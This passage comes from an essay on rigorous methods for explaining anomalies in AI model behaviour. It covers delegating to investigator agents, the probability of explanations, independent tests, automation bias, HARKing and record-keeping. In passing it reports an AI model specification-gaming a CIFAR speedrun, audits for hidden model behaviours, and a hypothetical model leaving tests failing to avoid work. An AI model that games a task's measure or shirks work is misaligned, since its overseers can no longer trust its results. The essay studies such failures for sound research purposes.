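This much testing is most valuable when a program can recognise success. In formal proof, a proof checker verifies every step, so nobody needs to trust the system that wrote the proof, and a thousand failed attempts don't make the successful one less certain. The speed of a program is also easy to measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system called TTT-Discover that improved on the best human versions of a GPU program by more than 15 percent. The program is used in the protein-structure model AlphaFold, and the engineers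 who had set the task called the result "legit".

A measured score is a weaker check than a formal proof, because an agent can sometimes raise the score without doing what the researchers wanted. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible. As the title indicates, Claude Fable 5 set a record and also exploited the gap between the task's wording and its intent.

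An explanation of an anomaly, such as "the new version fails because it runs out of tokens," usually has no such checker. A program can check a prediction based on the explanation, such as that failures will halve when the token limit doubles, but a rival explanation may lead to the same prediction. The number of failed attempts also matters, unlike in formal proof, because an agent that tests fifty false explanations at the 5 percent significance level should expect two or three to pass by chance.

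Planted causes are useful for comparing pipelines before using one, because the correct answers are known. They can't show whether a pipeline is right about an anomaly whose cause nobody planted, and AI reviewers can't yet be relied on for that either. The built-in reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues correctly rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't test whether it would recognise a good one.

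### What to delegate now

Researchers can already hand over the stages whose results they can check, and keep for themselves the decisions that have no checker.

| Stage | What agents can do | What the researcher should do |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the anomaly | Rerun both versions and count failures | Define a failure, and read a sample of runs |
| Proposing explanations | Suggest many in separate sessions | Add missing ones, and approve any rejection |
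| Running tests | Write the code, edit prompts and collect outputs | Fix the predictions and sample sizes beforehand |
| Auditing | Repeat the analysis and search the logs for unreported attempts | Check the alarms and some of the work that passed |
| Interpreting | List rival readings of the results | Decide what the results support |

Having the researcher approve an agent's decision to reject an explanation takes little time and guards against the most damaging habit in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The agent can keep a list of every explanation it rejects, with the test it used and the number of runs. If it dismissed the token limit after only ten runs, the researcher can see this and ask for more runs.

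Researchers should interpret the results themselves for now, partly because a prompt can shift an agent's verdict while barely changing its estimates. A rerun that compares only the estimates would miss this. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that progress will be quickest on work with a verifiable result, so interpretation may be among the last stages to improve.

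The researcher's time limits how much delegation is worthwhile. Checking 100 automated investigations at 2.2 hours each would take a person more than five working weeks. Kirgis and his team spent over a hundred hours reading their agents' logs from only a handful of runs. Tan argues that the bottleneck has moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. A pipeline can easily screen fifty explanations, but it should send the researcher only the few that hold up in new runs, along with the complete logs.

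## Deciding whether to adopt an explanation, and recording it

Even a good test passes some false explanations, so the probability that a passing explanation is true depends on what fraction of the tested explanations are true. Suppose a test passes 80 percent of true explanations (its power) and 5 percent of false ones. If one in five explanations is true, then out of 100 explanations, 16 of the 20 true ones and 4 of the 80 false ones pass, so an explanation that passes is 80 percent likely to be true. If only one in twenty is true, about 4 true ones and nearly 5 false ones pass, and the probability is only 46 percent.

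Each independent test that the explanation passes multiplies the odds that it is true by the test's power divided by its false-positive rate, here 0.80 / 0.05 = 16.

| Share of suggestions that are true | After one pass | After two independent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 46% | 93% |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 72% |

*The Certainty Bound* (2026) gives the break-even point. With these error rates, most explanations that pass are false if fewer than one in 17 suggestions is true. Too few runs reduce the test's power, and at 35 percent power the break-even point rises to one in eight.

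### How often suggestions are true

The share of true suggestions varies widely with the subject. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) asked language models for claims about how the design and training settings of small neural networks interact. Complete tables of results exist for these networks, so a program could check every claim. GPT-6 Astra's claims were true 69 percent of the time on one benchmark and 90 percent on the other, compared with 11 and 14 percent for claims picked at random.

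Hidden behaviours are much harder to guess. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5's list of ten guesses included the true behaviour in 35.5 percent of investigations that used chat alone. If each successful list had one right guess, fewer than 4 percent of all the guesses were right, and a guess that then passed one test would be 37 percent likely to be true. Haiku is a small model, and its first guess was probably better than its tenth. A team that keeps records can replace these figures with its own by counting how many suggested explanations for past anomalies held up.

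Picking the most impressive suggestions can lower the share that are true. Yang and Shi also tuned a set of instructions so that a judge model would rate the resulting hypotheses as novel and good. The ratings rose, but the share of true hypotheses fell by 46 to 68 percent for all three models they tried. They tuned only one such set, so the size of the drop may be unusual. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. The judge models' ratings never correlated with the scientists' above 0.35, and the judge models scored almost everything as acceptable.

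### When a second pass adds little

The jump from 46 to 93 percent requires the second test to be independent of the first. Suppose an edit removes apologies from a chatbot's answers, and the judge model wrongly counts apologies as refusals. Refusals will seem to fall every time anyone repeats the test with that judge.

Even an uncommon fault can make repeating a test much less useful if every repeat shares it. Suppose that 3 of the 5 percentage points in the false-positive rate come from faults that recur in every repeat, and the rest from chance. A false explanation then passes twice about 3 percent of the time, instead of the 0.25 percent expected if the repeats were independent. If one suggestion in twenty is true, the second pass raises the probability that the explanation is true from 46 to only 53 percent, and more repeats with the same judge won't help.

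Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) likewise argue in *Phantom Evidence* that when results share a model, a shortcut or contaminated data, adding more of them eventually stops adding evidence. Yang and Shi apply this rule to their own main finding. It passed three planned tests, but they count these as one confirmation because all three used the same 24 runs of the method under study.

A useful repeat of the test changes whatever could have produced a false pass. It uses new tasks, a reworded prompt, a different judge or a counting program, and, if possible, a different kind of edit. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that models trained on similar literature may make the same errors, so switching to another company's model helps less than it might seem to.

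Passing a test is also weaker evidence when other attempts went unreported. In an example by Kamitani and Shirakawa, a convincing result multiplies the odds by 45, but by less than 3 if it is the best of 20 independent analyses.

### Matching the standard to the use

How probable an explanation needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. If acting on a true explanation gains G and acting on a false one loses L, acting is worthwhile when

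P(explanation is true) > L / (G + L).

Suppose a researcher suspects that one sentence in a prompt makes a model stop early. Deleting it would save ten hours of failed runs if the suspicion is right and waste one hour if it's wrong, so the deletion is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than about a 9 percent chance of being right. If publishing a false claim would do ten times as much harm as publishing a true one would do good, the claim should be more than about 91 percent likely to be true before it is published. If one in twenty such suggestions is true, passing one test justifies the deletion, but publication requires passing two independent tests.

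| Use | Reasonable standard |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to test next | The explanation makes a testable prediction |
| A reversible fix | One passed test, then a check that the fix worked |
| A published claim about what triggers a behaviour | Passes on different data, a control edit, and a report of every failed test |
| A published claim about intent | Several tests on which rival motives predict different results, and evidence against a misunderstanding |
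| Releasing a model | The standard for the claim involved, plus a safeguard that works if the explanation is wrong |

These standards are proposals, though Dubois and colleagues make a similar distinction. They let a team act directly on a pattern that a scanner flags, but ask for baselines and proper statistics when the team uses the pattern to support a research claim.

A fix is reversible only if someone would notice that it had failed. For example, an instruction that stops a model from writing about being tested may remove the best sign that the model suspects a test without removing the suspicion itself.

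Claims about intent need more evidence than claims about triggers because the 5 percent false-positive rate covers only chance. A false claim about a trigger, such as "Removing this sentence lowers the failure rate," will pass only through luck or a faulty measurement. A false claim about intent, such as "The model left the tests failing to avoid work," can also pass because a confused model might respond to the same edit in the same way. Suppose a rival motive would produce the predicted result half the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 instead of 16, and raises a 20 percent probability to 29 percent instead of 80. Reaching 90 percent would take eight independent passes, or far fewer if the researcher found a test in which the two motives would produce different results. Karvonen and colleagues recommend verifying such claims with interventions, but acknowledge that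 it is often hard to design an edit that isolates the supposed cause.

### What a suggestion does to the researcher

The researcher deciding whether to adopt an explanation has usually already read the investigator model's answer. No published experiment seems to have tested how reading it affects safety researchers working on an anomaly. The nearest evidence comes from studies of writers, puzzle solvers and physicians.

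In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people for arguments supporting a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half first had to write at least three ideas of their own. The first group produced 3.9 ideas on average, compared with 5.6 for the second, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.063). The first group's ideas were clearly closer to the model's, with a similarity score of 0.90, compared with 0.65 for the second group's. The experiment shows that people who see the model's ideas first add less to them, but it doesn't show that the model narrowed anyone's thinking, because each person's ideas were about equally varied in both groups.

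The evidence on confidence is stronger. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people play a version of the 2-4-6 task with a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
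|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Told to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

The drop in the last row was mostly appropriate, since seven in ten of those participants still had the rule wrong. Batista and Griffiths also prove that even a perfectly rational person who mistakes examples chosen to fit their guess for random ones will become steadily more certain but, on average, get no closer to the truth. A researcher runs the same risk by naming a favourite explanation and asking the investigator model for relevant transcripts instead of drawing them at random.

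The most realistic experiments have involved physicians. In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, the score was 75 percent. About 96 percent in both groups agreed that the AI's recommendations had raised their confidence. But among those who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 percent of cases after they consulted the AI.

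Seeing the AI's opinion first did no harm in that trial, probably because the AI alone scored higher than the unaided physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which the advice was often wrong. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which covered evaluating AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent did. Physicians whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent, while those with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice was worse than none.

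Results from ordinary practice are more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though a suggestion could still influence a decision without recognisably changing the notes.

### Writing your own candidates first

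A researcher can limit these effects by writing down candidate explanations before asking the model. This takes little time. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, people who wrote their own ideas first spent 711 seconds on the task instead of 575. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added 57 seconds to a case of about ten minutes, or 92 seconds among physicians who followed the instructions.

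Neither experiment shows that having a researcher propose explanations before seeing the model's list leads to more correct answers. It may still be worthwhile because the true cause is often missing from that list, and a researcher who hasn't seen it is more likely to add something different. The step is worth ten minutes when a wrong explanation could end up in a paper or a release decision. It's reasonable to skip it for a prompt tweak that anyone can undo.

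The researcher should not show their list of explanations to the investigator model. Everett and colleagues compared an AI's diagnoses with physicians' in 58 cases. The AI repeated all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had seen them, and in 3 percent when it hadn't. Telling it to disregard them didn't always work. An investigator model's agreement is therefore very little evidence if it has already read the researcher's list.

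People who write a list first can grow attached to it. Clinicians interviewed for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* tended to anchor on the diagnoses they had made without help. The scientists surveyed by Bao and colleagues were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled their own. One untested remedy is to have a colleague merge the two lists and remove the names before anyone assigns probabilities.

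The merged list also needs a "no effect" hypothesis. Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested proposed "no effect" hypotheses much less often than scientists did. In 90.6 percent of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, none of the models did. For an anomaly, this hypothesis might be "the new training had no effect on refusals, and something else changed that week".

Another aid is a second opinion on each suggestion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice with deliberate errors in half the cases. They scored higher when each piece of advice came with an accuracy rating averaged over three models from different families. Alongside these ratings they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, so the trial can't show which of the two helped.

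### HARKing

*HARKing*, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as if it had come before them. The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term in 1998. Forming hypotheses from results is a normal part of research, and most candidate explanations start that way. Misrepresenting when a hypothesis was formed is harmful because readers then credit it with a prediction that nobody made.

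A write-up drafted by an investigator model can omit failed explanations without anyone intending to mislead. For example, a researcher might test four explanations, find that only the token limit survives, then paste the results into a chat and ask for a write-up. The model could naturally begin with "we hypothesised that the token limit was responsible" and leave out the three explanations that failed.

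A dated record prevents this because anyone can check whether a prediction came before its test. Yang and Shi's paper is a good example. They wrote down their criteria before each of 17 stages and label every claim as planned or post hoc (formed afterwards). Their main finding began as the best of 19 set-ups, which they noticed only when they rescored old results. They disclose this and report new runs, in which the gain shrank slightly, from 1.98 to 1.77 more true claims per run than expected. They also report that a benefit found with their original measure vanished when they corrected the measure.

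The record should contain:

- *The prompts, word for word*, because a leading prompt may account for the answer.
- *The exact version of every model, with dates.* Yang and Shi checked theirs against the software's own logs.
- *Every candidate*, including rejected ones, since their number determines how strict the tests must be.
- *Every test, including failures and abandoned attempts.*
- *Who or what judged the results.* Judge models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models, and Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole scanner again whenever the judge model changes.

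Researchers can change their plans as long as they record the changes. Batista and Griffiths planned to use Claude Haiku 4.5 to mark participants' answers but switched to a cheaper Gemini model. They disclose this along with changes to their statistics and their handling of incomplete data, so readers can decide whether the changes matter.

Here is a record for a constructed anomaly, the coding model that leaves more tests failing than its predecessor. All the entries are invented.

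| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Anomaly | Tests left failing in 60 of 200 runs by the new version and 24 of 200 by the old. New samples: 59 and 25 |
| Checks, 9 Nov | Researcher A read the grading code and 20 transcripts per version. One comparison made |
| Data set aside, 10:00 | Half the tasks, with all their runs |
| Researcher's candidates, 10:15 | (1) The testing tool times out. (2) The new version runs out of tokens |
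| Prompt, 10:40 | "The tests failed after the model's last edit in these runs. What could have caused this, inside or outside the model?" Versions labelled A and B |
| Investigator model | model-x-2026-10-14, three new sessions, researcher's candidates withheld |
| Model's candidates | (1) again. (3) It stops early, thinking it has finished. (4) It avoids tedious work. (5) It misreads an instruction about test files |
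| Predictions, 11:30 | If (1), tripling the time limit at least halves failures. If (2), doubling the token limit does |
| Test 1: failed | Longer time limit: 55 of 200. Unchanged: 58 of 200. Rejected (1) |
| Test 2: passed | Higher token limit: 26 of 200. Unchanged: 61. Control edit (more open files allowed): 57 |
| Test 3: passed | Test 2 on the set-aside tasks: 28 of 200 against 59. Old version: 23 against 26 |
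| Untested | (3), (4), (5) |
| Judges | The test suite counted failures. Researcher B checked 40 runs without knowing the condition |
| Post hoc | Failures cluster in tasks with long files. Noticed after test 2, untested |
| Decision, 12 Nov | Researcher A adopted (2) and raised the limit. Probability 20% before testing, 84–98% after |
| Not claimed | Why the new version uses more tokens, or anything about its motives |

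The upper figure in the decision assumes that tests 2 and 3 are independent. The lower one assumes that shared faults are as common as in the earlier example. The tests could share a fault because the same test suite counted the failures in both. Either figure justifies raising a token limit. For publication, the researcher would want another test that counts failures without using that suite.

### The checklist

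In the last column, "experiment" means someone has measured the failure or the benefit of the practice, "cases" means investigators have reported it from real work, and "argument" means the only support is reasoning.

| Practice, in working order | Failure it guards against | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the studied model with new samples | Explaining a chance result | Experiment |
| 2. Read the grading code and some transcripts | Explaining a measurement fault | Cases |
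| 3. Count every comparison, including abandoned ones | A false finding from a long search | Experiment |
| 4. Set data aside before any model sees it | Testing an explanation on the data that suggested it | Experiment |
| 5. Write your own candidates and keep them from the model | A shorter joint list, and an echo mistaken for agreement | Experiment, but on writers and physicians |
| 6. Ask a neutral question and hide which version is which | An answer that comes from the prompt or the labels | Experiment for wording, argument for hiding labels |
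| 7. Ask again with the result reversed | An explanation that would fit any result | Argument |
| 8. Collect candidates in separate sessions and by different methods | A list without the true cause | Experiment |
| 9. Add a measurement fault, a harmless cause, "no effect" and "none of these" | A list biased towards striking explanations | Cases, and experiment for "no effect" |
| 10. Write down each rival's prediction and the number of runs before testing | HARKing, and tests that any explanation would pass | Argument |
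| 11. Test cases where the behaviour should not occur | Confirmation bias | Experiment, including Jhaveri and colleagues |
| 12. Change one feature and run a control edit | Crediting the wrong feature | Cases |
| 13. Check the judge against a person who doesn't know the condition | An effect created by the judge's errors | Cases |
| 14. Repeat with new data, a new prompt and a new judge | A shared fault that passes twice | Argument |
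| 15. Set the required probability according to the use | Publishing too early, or overtesting a trivial fix | Argument |
| 16. Keep the full record and label what is post hoc | HARKing, and faults that a finished report hides | Experiment for keeping logs and code, argument for the rest |
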